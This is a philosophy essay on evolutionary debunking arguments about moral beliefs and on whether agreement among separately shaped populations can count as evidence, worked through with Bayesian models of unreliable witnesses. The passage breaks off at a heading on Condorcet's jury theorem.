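# Agreement Between Separately Shaped Populations as Evidence Against Debunking

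## What debunking takes away and what agreement might restore

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification because the process that produced it has no connection to its truth. Philosophers have made such arguments about beliefs concerning God, mathematics, colour and ordinary objects such as tables. Many of the best-known ones concern morality, where the process is natural selection, though it could equally be upbringing or a designer who picks someone's values. Most of this work considers a single population with a single history, but several populations with different histories may hold the same belief. If the belief's origin in each population deprives it of evidential weight, the agreement between them might still supply some. Whether it does depends partly on what a debunking argument takes away, and philosophers disagree about that.

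### The belief pill

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines one pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. Someone goes through life believing that Napoleon lost, then discovers that somebody once slipped them the second pill. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* quotes Joyce's verdict that the discovery does not show the belief is false, but is enough to put it "on the dubious list".

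Epistemologists call a discovery of this kind an undercutting defeater. It casts doubt on the grounds for a belief but leaves open whether the belief is true. A rebutting defeater, by contrast, is a reason to think the belief false, such as a reliable eyewitness report that Napoleon won. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, illustrates undercutting with a person who learns that someone doctored the evidence for a hypothesis. The hypothesis may still be true, but that evidence no longer supports it. The pill-taker is in the same position, and can find new evidence in a history book.

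Joyce thinks moral beliefs resemble the Napoleon belief. On his account, natural selection gave humans a capacity for moral judgement because it helped them cooperate, and the process that yields their moral beliefs is "entirely independent of their truth". One could reply that selection supplied at most the capacity, while upbringing and circumstance determine the particular judgements. Joyce answers by imagining a different pill that makes a person form beliefs about Napoleon, while random triggers in the surroundings determine which ones. Those beliefs seem no better justified than the original one.

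### Truth-tracking as a ratio of probabilities

The phrase "independent of their truth" needs a more precise definition. Sinclair finds considerable agreement on a minimal one, under which a process fails to track the truth if one can explain the resulting beliefs without invoking or assuming that they are true. Sinclair points out that this is too strict as a test of justification. People justifiably believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining why they believe it.

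A definition in terms of probability avoids the difficulty. A process is truth-tracking if it is more likely to produce a belief when the belief is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more likely. With C for a claim and E for a piece of evidence,

likelihood ratio = Pr(E | C) / Pr(E | not-C),

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose a thermometer shows 70 degrees with probability 0.9 if the room is at 70 degrees and with probability 0.05 if it is not. The ratio is 18, and Bayes's theorem tells the reader to multiply the odds they gave beforehand by 18, so that even odds become 18 to 1. The Waterloo pill produces its belief with certainty whether Napoleon lost or won. Its ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were. The support that one source's report gives a claim when taken alone is that source's individual credibility, and at a ratio of 1 there is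 none.

In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) turn this into a general criterion. A person's justification J for believing C is debunked exactly when the person learns that J is no more likely to hold if C is true than if C is false. In their example, Carlos concludes that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A from Alice. Carlos then learns that Alice gives every student an A, so Bob was just as likely to get one if he was a bad student.

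The criterion follows from the ordinary notion of evidence. By Bayes's theorem,

Pr(C | J) / Pr(C) = Pr(J | C) / Pr(J),

and Pr(J) is an average of Pr(J | C) and Pr(J | not-C), weighted by the probabilities of C and not-C. The fraction therefore exceeds 1 precisely when Pr(J | C) is greater than Pr(J | not-C). Someone who learns that it is not greater has learned that J was never evidence for C at all. Short of that, a person may learn that J is weaker evidence than it seemed, which brings the ratio closer to 1 and leaves some support standing.

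Bourget and Mendelovici apply the criterion to individual justifications rather than to whole beliefs. They describe Wilma, who has an inborn and unshakeable belief that parents ought to care for their children, and who later meets a strong philosophical argument for the same conclusion. When she learns that selection implanted the belief regardless of any moral facts, the mere fact that she has it stops counting in its favour. The argument still counts, even though it played no part in causing or sustaining the belief. Agreement should be treated the same way, because the fact that five populations believe C is a different possible justification for C from the fact that one does, and the criterion has to be applied to it separately.

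### What "if false" means for a moral claim

Napoleon might have lost or won at Waterloo, so it makes sense to ask what the pill-taker would have believed if he had won. It is harder to ask the same kind of question about basic moral claims, because if it is wrong to cause agony for amusement, it presumably would have been wrong however history had gone, much as 1 + 1 would still have been 2. Philosophers call such claims necessary if true.

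The usual test for whether a belief tracks the truth is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, shows that moral beliefs pass this test too easily to satisfy a debunker. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, a true basic moral belief passes automatically, because there is no possible situation in which it is false. Beliefs about particular cases pass for another reason. Had the invasion of Iraq not been wrong, it would have differed in some non-moral respect, perhaps in the deaths it caused, and people's opinion of it would have differed too. Clarke-Doane adds that the comparison with the pill fails because Napoleon's defeat, unlike a basic moral truth, was not necessary. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a summary of a dissertation,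 accepts that necessary truths are a problem for such tests but concludes that the underlying worry survives.

It survives because "if false" can also be read as concerning what a person may reasonably suppose. Two people who disagree about whether eating animals is wrong can both hold that the right answer, whichever it is, is necessarily true. Each can still ask what one would expect to observe if the other were right. The probabilities in the likelihood ratio are then degrees of reasonable expectation, and a person works them out by temporarily setting aside their own opinion on C. Bourget and Mendelovici call this bracketing. Their example is Fred, who knows that he has no lottery tickets and will not win. If someone asks how likely he would be to win with half the tickets, he should answer "one half", not "zero, because I know I will not win".

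Clarke-Doane raises two objections to this reading. The first is that beliefs nobody meant to attack also fail the test. Some ontologists hold that particles arranged in the shape of a rock do not compose any further object, and if they were right, everyone would still believe in rocks. A debunker can accept this result, because the universal belief in rocks is poor evidence against an ontologist whose theory predicts the same belief. The second objection is that a debunker who assigns moral beliefs a low reasonable probability has simply assumed that they are unjustified. That is fair against anyone who starts from a low probability, but a likelihood ratio of 1 involves no such assumption. It means that the existence of the belief leaves the probability of C unchanged, whatever that probability was.

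### The hive bees and moral realism

Charles Darwin gave the example that still frames the debate. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he imagined humans raised under exactly the same conditions as hive bees. Unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin did not doubt that such creatures would have a conscience, but its content would suit their way of life.

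*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) uses this kind of contingency to argue against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Antirealism denies this. Street imagines humans who had evolved more like lions, bonobos or social insects. Males in the lion-like population would feel they ought to kill offspring that were not their own, the bonobo-like humans would have a very different sense of when sex is appropriate, and the insect-like humans would care about their own survival only so far as it served the community. Their considered moral judgements would presumably have differed from ours in corresponding ways.

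Street argues that the realist must say how selection and the independent moral truths are related. If they are unrelated, forming values under the pressure of selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting wind and tide steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Street thinks careful reflection does not help, because people can assess one moral judgement only by relying on other moral judgements, and selection has influenced all of them.

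Suppose instead that evolution and moral truth are related because selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis with a better rival. On the rival hypothesis, moral judgements spread because they linked circumstances to useful responses, somewhat as a reflex pulls a hand from a hot surface. A creature that feels it ought to help those who have helped it will benefit from cooperation, and this explains why such judgements spread without appealing to moral truths. Street concludes that we should give up realism. If moral truth depends on what people would value after reflection, we should expect their values to correspond to moral truths.

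This argument already uses agreement as evidence in favour of debunking. Street points to judgements common across times and cultures, for example that people owe more to their own children than to strangers, or that being treated well by someone is a reason to treat them well in return. We would expect such judgements to be common if natural selection had shaped human values, and Street counts their prevalence as evidence that it did. Wide agreement on a belief can therefore be a sign of the influence that makes the belief suspect.

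Philosophers still dispute whether evolution undermines moral beliefs this badly. Sinclair concludes that sweeping arguments like Joyce's are ineffective against people who do not already accept their conclusion. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, also finds Joyce's more recent case for the unreliability of moral intuitions unpersuasive. Without settling this dispute, we can grant the debunker that each population's belief is worthless as evidence and ask what follows when several populations agree.

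### Disagreement or a missing connection

The hive bees and the boat to Bermuda suggest different faults, which Mogensen's thesis separates. The first is that the evolutionary explanation of moral beliefs makes no reference to their truth. The second is that these beliefs reflect an accident of ancestry, which Mogensen illustrates with the tail of a whale. Whales have horizontal flukes, while fish have upright tail fins, because whales descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, not because of anything about life in the sea. Mogensen argues that debunking arguments based on the first fault fail, but that one based on the second succeeds.

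Accidents of ancestry do not obviously affect whether a belief is justified. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, proposes that if they do, it is because they reveal disagreement. Roger White had earlier made this connection, and Tersman (2015), in *Debunking and Disagreement*, asks whether the sceptical challenges from debunking and disagreement interact. Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, rejects all but one version of the evolutionary argument, which relies on a symmetry of evidence between disagreeing parties.

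Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, reconstructs the reasoning in steps. Had humans evolved differently, they would have held moral beliefs that conflict with ours, and so would have disagreed with us. Their disagreement matters as much as that of real people, because it is only by chance that they don't exist. Someone who faces an equally well-placed opponent, with no independent evidence to decide between them, should suspend judgement. Bogardus and Mogensen differ over why the opponent is equally well placed. Bogardus holds that the hive people would have evidence of the same kind and quality as ours. Mogensen allows that their intuitions, and so their evidence, would be different, but sees no reason to treat one's own intuitions as the better guide.

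If the debunking argument relies on disagreement, agreement removes one of its premises. If the hive people, the lion people and everyone else condemned the killing of brothers, no one would have an opponent whose dissent required them to suspend judgement. In practice, agreement only partly answers the argument, because dissent also matters if it comes from populations that could easily have existed, and the actual populations are a small sample of those. Agreement among five populations makes dissent among the rest less likely but does not rule it out.

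Critics doubt that merely possible dissenters count. In *Interworld Disagreement*, Moruzzi and Volpe (2019) argue that people in different possible worlds do not genuinely disagree. They borrow an example from John MacFarlane in which Jane says that Mars has two moons and June, her counterpart in another possible world, denies it. June may be right about Mars in her own world. A necessary moral truth would not vary between worlds, so the example is weaker against moral disagreement than against astronomical disagreement, but Moruzzi and Volpe also have other objections to the idea of disagreement between worlds.

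Klenk instead argues that if evolution had gone only slightly differently, people would not have disagreed with us about every moral belief. If it had gone very differently, they might have, but they would not have been our epistemic peers, whether that means having equal evidence and skill or being equally likely to be right. By the same reasoning, if hive people are too unlike us for their disagreement to count as evidence, their agreement can hardly count for much either.

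Street and Joyce instead see the problem as the missing connection between the process that shaped our beliefs and the truth. If every social species anywhere had to value its young to survive, there would be no dissenters, but selection would still have produced the belief that the young matter whether or not it was true.

Koon (2021) tests this with a thought experiment in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*. Explorers from Earth meet the Transarcturians, a species with science, universities and ethics much like those of humans. The Transarcturians also believe that no one may enter certain forests. When they approach one, they feel that they ought to go no further, but can give no reason except that the place is forbidden. The explorers find lead underground and hypothesise that it came from the decay of radioactive thorium. The thorium would have caused mutations in eggs and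 sperm, so selection favoured an inborn aversion to the places where it lay. Koon concludes that Transarcturians who learn this are no longer justified in believing that the forests are really forbidden, although the whole species shares the belief.

Someone who thinks disagreement is the trouble could reply that the human visitors do not share the belief that the forests are forbidden, and that Transarcturians from a planet without thorium would not have shared it either. We can change the case to meet this reply by putting thorium wherever intelligent life can arise, so that every species, including the visitors, feels the prohibition. No one now disagrees, but the thorium explains the belief exactly as well as before, and it is hard to see that anyone has gained a reason to think the forests forbidden. For beliefs that rest on intuition alone, then, the missing connection seems to undermine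 them even when no one disagrees.

### Beliefs that could not have been otherwise

Clarke-Doane draws a more hopeful conclusion from inevitability. A belief is safe if the people who hold it could not easily have held a false one. Creatures who thought it good to kill their offspring would have left few descendants, so humans could not easily have failed to believe that it is bad. If that belief is necessarily true, it could not have been false, so humans could not easily have been wrong about it. The debunker's evolutionary story therefore helps to establish that the belief is safe, because it shows how strongly selection favoured it.

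Clarke-Doane generalises this into a principle called Modal Security, on which information undermines beliefs of some kind only if it gives a reason to think that they are not both safe and sensitive. It is puzzling how information could oblige anyone to abandon a set of beliefs without giving a reason to doubt that they were almost bound to be true. *Modal Security* (2019) examines a later version, which applies to individual beliefs and only to evidence that undercuts them.

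A natural objection is that Modal Security would seem to protect astrology too, if astrological truths were necessary and astrologers could not easily have believed otherwise. Clarke-Doane replies that the mistake would lie in granting that astrologers' beliefs are true and initially justified. But the argument for the safety of moral beliefs begins by granting the same things about moral beliefs, so debunkers can challenge it there. The Transarcturians could likewise argue that their beliefs are safe because the zones are necessarily forbidden and no Transarcturian could easily have thought otherwise.

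Koon responds by requiring independent evidence. Someone with good reason to doubt a faculty's reliability may not use its own output to defend it, and if the balance of evidence from other sources suggests that it is unreliable, the beliefs it produces lose their justification. Clarke-Doane anticipates this kind of demand and observes that perception could not meet it either, since every account of how eyes became reliable assumes a world that people know through perception. But Koon stresses that the evolutionary account of vision predicts accuracy, because an animal that misjudges where predators are is unlikely to survive long, while the corresponding account of moral judgement predicts cooperation and makes no prediction about accuracy.

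Both sides can be partly right. We judge whether a belief is safe after granting that C is true, whereas the likelihood ratio compares how probable the belief is if C is true with how probable it is if C is false. If selection was bound to produce the belief, then Pr(belief | C) and Pr(belief | not-C) are both close to 1, and so is their ratio. Clarke-Doane may therefore be right that people who already have good reason to accept a core moral belief need not give it up on learning where it came from. But the fact that everyone holds the belief gives an undecided person no reason to accept it.

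### The question about agreement

Two kinds of independence affect whether several populations can provide better evidence than one. Populations are causally independent when none influenced another and no common influence made them agree. They are conditionally independent when, given whether claim C is true, learning whether one population believes C does not change the probability that another does.

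Two populations can have no causal contact and still hold beliefs that are not conditionally independent. Suppose social species live on two planets that have never exchanged a signal, and an observer does not know what selection does to the values of social species. When the observer learns that one species thinks kin deserve special care, it becomes more likely that the other thinks so too, whether or not kin do deserve it. For this observer, then, the two beliefs are not conditionally independent. In the more familiar case, the populations do have a common cause, such as a shared parent culture, that produces the same belief in each of them whether or not it is true.

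The argument should rest on how strongly the agreement itself favours C over not-C. Arguing in stages instead, from agreement to good reasoning and from good reasoning to truth, is risky, as Bourget and Mendelovici show. Vera's top mark from Fred is evidence that she is a good student, and being a good student is evidence that she will get into a certain graduate programme. But Fred helps decide admissions there and tends to block his best students, so her top mark is not evidence that she will get in.

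Let B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ stand for the facts that each of n populations believes C. The debunker has shown, for every one of them taken alone, that

Pr(Bᵢ | C) / Pr(Bᵢ | not-C) = 1.

These individual ratios do not by themselves fix the ratio for the whole group, which also depends on how the beliefs hang together if C is true and how they hang together if it is false. A single witness with no credibility poses no puzzle; several who agree do, and Michael Huemer's case for moral realism from the spread of liberal values would gain or lose by the answer, as would any inference from the agreement of populations whose makers chose their values. The question is whether

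Pr(B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ | C) / Pr(B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ | not-C)

is greater than 1.

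## Independent witnesses with little or no credibility of their own

### Lewis's unreliable witnesses

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis discussed "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story", an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, which may also have been improbable beforehand. Lewis nevertheless thought that the agreement makes the story highly probable, because false witnesses have a very large number of stories to choose from and are unlikely to choose the same one if they have not conferred. He compared this coincidence to drawing marbles one after another from a very large number and getting the only white one each time.

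Lewis wanted to apply the lesson to memory. He thought that seeming to remember an event gives a person a slight reason to believe it happened, and that many memories that fit together can add up to a strong reason. But as Olsson (2002) puts it in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Lewis held that coherence "cannot create credibility from scratch" and can only amplify credibility that already exists. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, quotes Lewis's comparison with a novel, whose events may fit together perfectly without giving anyone a reason to think they happened.

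Laurence BonJour accepted the first of these claims and rejected the second in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified only by fitting together with other beliefs, so he needed agreement to produce credibility that no belief had by itself. He argued that enough agreement among independent witnesses leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if all of them are known liars. If BonJour was right, a debunker could prove that each population's belief is worthless as evidence and still lose the argument once several populations agreed.

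### Why worthless reports add up to nothing

In 1997 the philosopher Michael Huemer proved that BonJour was wrong, at least on a natural reading of what "independent" and "no credibility" mean. The proof is short when we put it in terms of likelihood ratios. Let W₁ and W₂ be the facts that the first and second witnesses assert claim C. If the reports are conditionally independent, we can multiply their probabilities:

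Pr(W₁ and W₂ | C) = Pr(W₁ | C) × Pr(W₂ | C)

Pr(W₁ and W₂ | not-C) = Pr(W₁ | not-C) × Pr(W₂ | not-C).

Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio for the pair of reports, which is the product of the two individual ratios. If neither witness has any credibility alone, both individual ratios are 1, so the ratio for the pair is also 1. The same is true for any number of such witnesses, if their reports are conditionally independent.

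Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, illustrates the result with a crime that has ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. Twenty witnesses with no individual credibility all name Smith, and the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.1.

Agreement amplifies existing credibility through the same multiplication. If each report has a ratio of only 2, ten reports have a joint ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is enough to raise Smith's probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.99. Conditional independence guarantees that two somewhat credible witnesses are better than one, although *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) shows that weaker conditions can be enough.

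Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, therefore judge Lewis's negative claim essentially correct, apart from a slight flaw in how he defined independence. They are more guarded about his positive claim, which needs agreement to raise probabilities far enough for people to rely on their memories. They find that such a large increase depends on the Principle of Indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them.

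### Liars, truth-tellers and chance

Many people find it hard to believe that twenty agreeing witnesses could leave the probability at 0.1, because they expect that twenty liars who had never met would not all pick Smith. Roche traces the puzzle to an assumption people easily make without noticing, that a witness we know nothing about is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar.

A witness like that would have a good deal of credibility. If Smith is guilty, the witness names him with probability 0.5. If Smith is innocent, the witness names him only by lying and picking him from the nine false names, which has a probability of 0.5 × 1/9, or about 0.056. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, so a single report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5.

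When there are ten suspects, a witness with no credibility is nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. Tomoji Shogenji used this point to explain why agreement among such witnesses is worthless. Suppose three witnesses each have a 0.1 chance of telling the truth and a 0.9 chance of lying. The probability that all three lie is 0.729 and the probability that all three tell the truth is 0.001, so all three lying is 729 times as likely. Three liars who each pick one of the nine false names at random will agree only once in 81 times. Dividing 729 by 81 gives 9, so once the witnesses agree, it is nine times as likely that they are all lying as that they are all telling the truth. These are the same odds as for a single witness, so their agreement adds no evidence about who is guilty.

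BonJour's liars seem more persuasive because a witness can be wrong most of the time and still do better than chance. Van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, gives the example of two witnesses who glimpse the last digit of a licence plate and are right only 30 per cent of the time. Someone guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. By a formula of Huemer's, if the two witnesses independently report the same digit, the probability that they are right is

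(9 × 0.3²) / (9 × 0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.81 / 1.30 = 0.62.

These witnesses are unreliable in the everyday sense, but each report still has a ratio above 1. They are therefore an example of what Lewis described, and they don't show that agreement can create support when the individual reports provide none. A debunked belief, by contrast, is supposed to be like a guessed digit.

### Huemer's revision

Huemer later decided that the proof of 1997 did not refute coherentism after all, because a coherentist could reject conditional independence. As Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, explains, the condition was there to exclude a witness who finds out what another has said and repeats it. A weaker condition would also exclude such copying, for example that when C is false, the first witness's assertion does not make the second's any more likely. For agreement to support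 C when neither report does so alone, it is necessary and sufficient that

Pr(W₂ | W₁, C) > Pr(W₂ | W₁, not-C).

Once the first witness has asserted C, the second must be more likely to concur if C is true than if it is false. Without assuming conditional independence, the likelihood ratio for the pair is the first witness's ratio, Pr(W₁ | C) / Pr(W₁ | not-C), multiplied by Pr(W₂ | W₁, C) / Pr(W₂ | W₁, not-C). If the first witness has no credibility alone, the first factor is 1, so the ratio for the pair exceeds 1 only if the second factor does.

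Two witnesses' agreement can be evidence even when neither report is evidence alone. In an artificial example, a machine tosses one fair coin for both witnesses if C is true and a separate fair coin for each if C is false. A witness asserts C on heads and stays silent on tails. Each witness asserts C half the time whether or not C is true, so neither report alone is evidence about C. But both assert C with probability 1/2 if C is true and 1/4 if it is false, so their agreement on C has a likelihood ratio of 2.

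The machine also illustrates a difficulty that Huemer noticed. Both witnesses keep silent with probability 1/2 if C is true and 1/4 if it is false, so their shared silence supports C exactly as strongly as their shared assertion. The problem is general. The probability that neither witness asserts C is

1 − Pr(W₁) − Pr(W₂) + Pr(W₁ and W₂),

whether we calculate it on the assumption that C is true or that it is false. If neither witness has credibility alone, Pr(W₁) and Pr(W₂) are the same on both assumptions. Whatever C's truth adds to the probability that both assert it, it must also add to the probability that neither does. Applied to populations, this would mean that if two societies support a moral claim by both believing it, two societies that both lack the belief support it as well.

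Huemer avoids this result by redefining what it means to have no credibility alone. On the new definition, a lone assertion has no credibility if C's probability stays the same when one witness asserts C *and the other does not*. The following made-up probabilities meet the new definition:

| What the witnesses do | Probability if C is true | Probability if C is false |
|---|---|---|
| Both assert C | 0.3 | 0.1 |
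| Only the first asserts C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only the second asserts C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither asserts C | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Agreement now has a ratio of 3, a lone assertion has a ratio of 1, and shared silence counts against C, as it should. Huemer's new conditions ensure that agreement supports C, although the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a possible complaint that he showed only that they are compatible with such support. If the first witness is equally likely to be alone in asserting C whether or not C is true, the second can be more likely to concur when C is true only if both are more likely to assert C when it is true.

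Under the new definition, however, the first witness's assertion of C is already evidence for C before we know what the second witness will do. According to the table, the first witness asserts C with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. A single assertion will also support C under any other numbers that fit Huemer's new conditions, because a lone assertion is equally likely whether C is true or false, and a joint assertion is more likely when C is true. Witnesses who satisfy the new definition therefore do not fit the debunker's premise that a population's belief is no evidence when we know nothing about other populations. Anyone who grants that premise has to return to the original definition and find a dependence like that of the coin-tossing machine.

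### What would tie the reports together

The machine works because the truth of C affects how the reports are connected without making either report more likely. It is hard to think of a natural process that does this for bare assertions, but easier if the witnesses add details. According to *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013), the impossibility results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details.

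To see how details could help, suppose two witnesses bear a grudge against Smith, and each accuses him with the same probability whether or not he is guilty. Each accuser also says what colour hat he wore, out of ten equally likely colours. If Smith is guilty, they saw him and report the true colour. If he is innocent, each invents one. A single report of "Smith, in a green hat" is no evidence, because it is equally likely in both cases. But if both accuse him, they are certain to name the same colour if he is guilty and have only a one in ten chance of doing so if he is innocent. Their agreement on the green hat therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10. Shared silence is not a problem here either, because if neither witness accuses Smith, the probability of his guilt is unchanged.

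For moral beliefs, a similar case would be two unconnected societies that both forbid killing and recognise the same peculiar list of exceptions. The list would play the same role as the hat if only moral truth made the exceptions match. But a debunker who denies that moral truths influence whether people condemn killing is unlikely to accept that they influence the exceptions. Huemer (2006) first proposed the weaker condition in a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, where he conceded that it was no clearer how a coherentist could justify it than how one could justify assuming both independence and individual credibility. Individually worthless reports can mathematically combine into evidence, but someone who relies on this has to explain what would make them agree more closely if C were true.

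### Sources that might track the truth

So far we have assumed that each report is known to be worthless, but more often people are unsure. Olsson models this uncertainty with witnesses to a crime, some of whom stood close by and are perfectly reliable, while the rest were far away and name suspects at random. Nobody knows which group the witnesses in court belong to. Poston works through the model in *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021) and shows that agreement between two witnesses raises the probability of what they say if and only if it is not certain that they are unreliable.

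We can illustrate this with a question that has ten possible answers, each with a prior probability of 0.10. Each source either tracks the truth and gives the right answer, or picks one of the ten at random. Let C be the claim that a particular answer is right, and suppose three sources give that answer.

If tracking is impossible, each source gives the answer with probability 0.1, whether or not the answer is right. All three give it with probability 0.1³, or 0.001, in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of C stays at 0.10.

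Next, suppose that each source separately has a 0.1 chance of tracking the truth. If C is true, a source gives the answer either because it tracks the truth or by luck, with a total probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If C is false, only luck can produce the answer, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After one report, the probability of C is

(0.1 × 0.19) / (0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.09) = 0.019 / 0.100 = 0.19.

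For three agreeing reports we cube 0.19 and 0.09:

(0.1 × 0.006859) / (0.1 × 0.006859 + 0.9 × 0.000729) = 0.0006859 / 0.0013420 = 0.51.

Finally, suppose that there is a 0.1 chance that all the sources track the truth, and that otherwise none of them does. One report still gives 0.19, because nothing has changed for a source taken alone. If C is true, however, all three now give the answer with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009, while if C is false they do so with probability 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. The result is

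(0.1 × 0.1009) / (0.1 × 0.1009 + 0.9 × 0.0009) = 0.01009 / 0.01090 = 0.93.

| Chance of tracking the truth | C after one report | C after three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 for each source separately | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 that all track, otherwise none | 0.19 | 0.93 |

The sources in the last two rows have the same individual credibility, but agreement is much stronger evidence in the last row because the reports there are not conditionally independent. If C is true, hearing one source report it makes it more likely that all of them track the truth, which raises the probability that the next will also report C from 0.19 to 0.57. If C is false and one source reports it, the sources must be picking at random, and the probability that the next one agrees is only 0.1. This is the inequality that Huemer required, and it holds here simply because we are unsure about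 something the sources have in common.

### When the debunker's premise is uncertain

Agreement in this example is also evidence about the sources. A single report leaves the chance that its source tracks the truth at 0.1, because a tracking source and a random one are equally likely to give any particular answer before we know which answer is right. When three sources agree, that chance rises to 0.92 in the all-or-none case, and to 0.27 for each source in the case where each has its own separate chance. If the debunker's premise is that these sources do not track the truth, their agreement is evidence against it.

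It can do so only because the premise was uncertain. Someone who starts out certain that the sources don't track the truth will stay certain however many of them agree, as in the case of the belief pill. Evolutionary debunking leaves more room for doubt, because a person can agree with Street that the tracking account is a worse hypothesis than its rival and still think it has some chance of being true. That person has to admit that a single population's moral belief provides a little evidence, which agreement can then amplify. The all-or-none version may also suit this kind of doubt better than the other version does, because if selection led one species to moral truths, it would be less surprising if it had done so for others.

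Poston thinks agreement can make a difference even to someone who starts by treating the reports as worthless. One night he saw an odd shadow in his two-year-old son's bedroom and dismissed it. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and some days after that the boy's six-year-old sister said "Oh, it's a snake". The children often pretended to see animals, and Poston gave no weight to any of these events alone, but together they prompted a search, which turned up a snake. Poston compares this to taking a coin from a jar of change and assuming it is fair. If 1,000 tosses then produce 723 heads, a sensible person drops the assumption. The usual rule for updating probabilities, however, does not let anyone abandon a claim held with probability 1. Poston proposes a different rule that lets people return to their underlying standards of evidence and revise what they had taken for granted.

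Critics have replied that an ideally rational parent would have given each event a tiny weight from the start. This disagreement has limited importance for debunking, because on either view the person who responds to the agreement was not entitled to completely rule out a connection between the reports and the truth. Poston's proposal protects agreement from debunkers who simply assume that there is no connection, but not from those who have established that there is none, as we could for the pill by examining how it works.

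### One answer among many

The result in the example depends heavily on there being ten possible answers. If there were only two, each with a prior probability of 0.5, and the chance that all three sources track the truth were still 0.1, random sources would all report C with probability 1/8 instead of 1/1,000. The probability of three reports of C would then be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2125 if C is right and 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 if it is wrong. The ratio would be only 1.9, compared with 112 for ten answers, and the probability of C would rise from 0.5 to 0.65.

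The claim with ten alternatives started out less probable but ended up more probable, at 0.93. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann call this reasoning "too-odd-not-to-be-true" in *Testimony*, a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). When several independent witnesses agree, an initially less plausible report can deserve more confidence than a more plausible one, because unreliable witnesses would seldom all have given it by chance.

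In another chapter of the book, Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Coherence*, imagine the search for a murder victim's body in Tokyo. Two witnesses who independently point to the same house give more coherent information than two who point to broad areas that overlap in a large district, although the body is much less likely beforehand to be in the house. For n conditionally independent and equally reliable witnesses who say exactly the same thing, they derive the probability that it is true:

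prior / (prior + (1 − prior) × (q/p)ⁿ),

where p is the probability that a witness makes the report if it is true and q the probability that a witness makes it if it is false. With a prior of 0.1, p at 0.19, q at 0.09 and three witnesses, the formula gives the 0.51 of the earlier example. A report that is hard to make by accident has a small q, so each further witness who makes it reduces the doubt by a large factor. If p and q are equal, the fraction q/p is 1 and the formula returns the prior, which is the impossibility result again.

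Bovens and Hartmann treat witnesses as either perfect or random, which makes the calculations easy, but few real witnesses are like this. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, objects that people who say something false are usually trying either to tell the truth or to hide it, and neither produces random answers. McGrew prefers to ask how likely a witness is to say something true and, if not, which false statement the witness would make.

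In one of McGrew's examples, a witness with a 0.75 chance of speaking truly announces the winner of a fair lottery with 100 tickets. If ticket 1 did not win, the witness would name it only by speaking falsely and picking it from the 99 false numbers, which has a probability of 0.25/99, or 1/396. A report that ticket 1 won is therefore 297 times as likely if ticket 1 won as if it did not, and it raises the probability that ticket 1 won from 0.01 to 0.75. By the same arithmetic, a second independent witness of this kind who also named ticket 1 would raise it to 0.999.

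McGrew then changes the witness to a woman whose brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened to harm her unless she announces that it won. If it did win, she has a 0.85 chance of telling the truth. If it lost, she has a 0.25 chance of speaking falsely, and 40 per cent of her false reports would name ticket 1, so the chance that she falsely announces ticket 1 is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The ratio falls from 297 to 8.5, and her report raises the probability that ticket 1 won to only 0.08. If a second sister under the same threat independently made the same announcement, the probability would rise to 0.42, compared with 0.999 for two impartial witnesses.

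Both lotteries have 100 possible answers, but the impartial witness's errors would be spread over all the losing tickets, while the sister's would fall disproportionately on one. To judge how impressive an agreement is, we therefore need to know which errors the sources were likely to make, as well as how many were possible. Unconnected societies agree that people ought to help their own children first, though people could conceivably hold a great many other views about whom to put first. Natural selection was not equally likely to produce each of these views. If it was almost bound to produce the preference for one's own children whether or not that preference was right, the number of alternatives adds almost nothing to the weight of the agreement.

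## Witnesses and voters who share a source

### Condorcet's jury theorem

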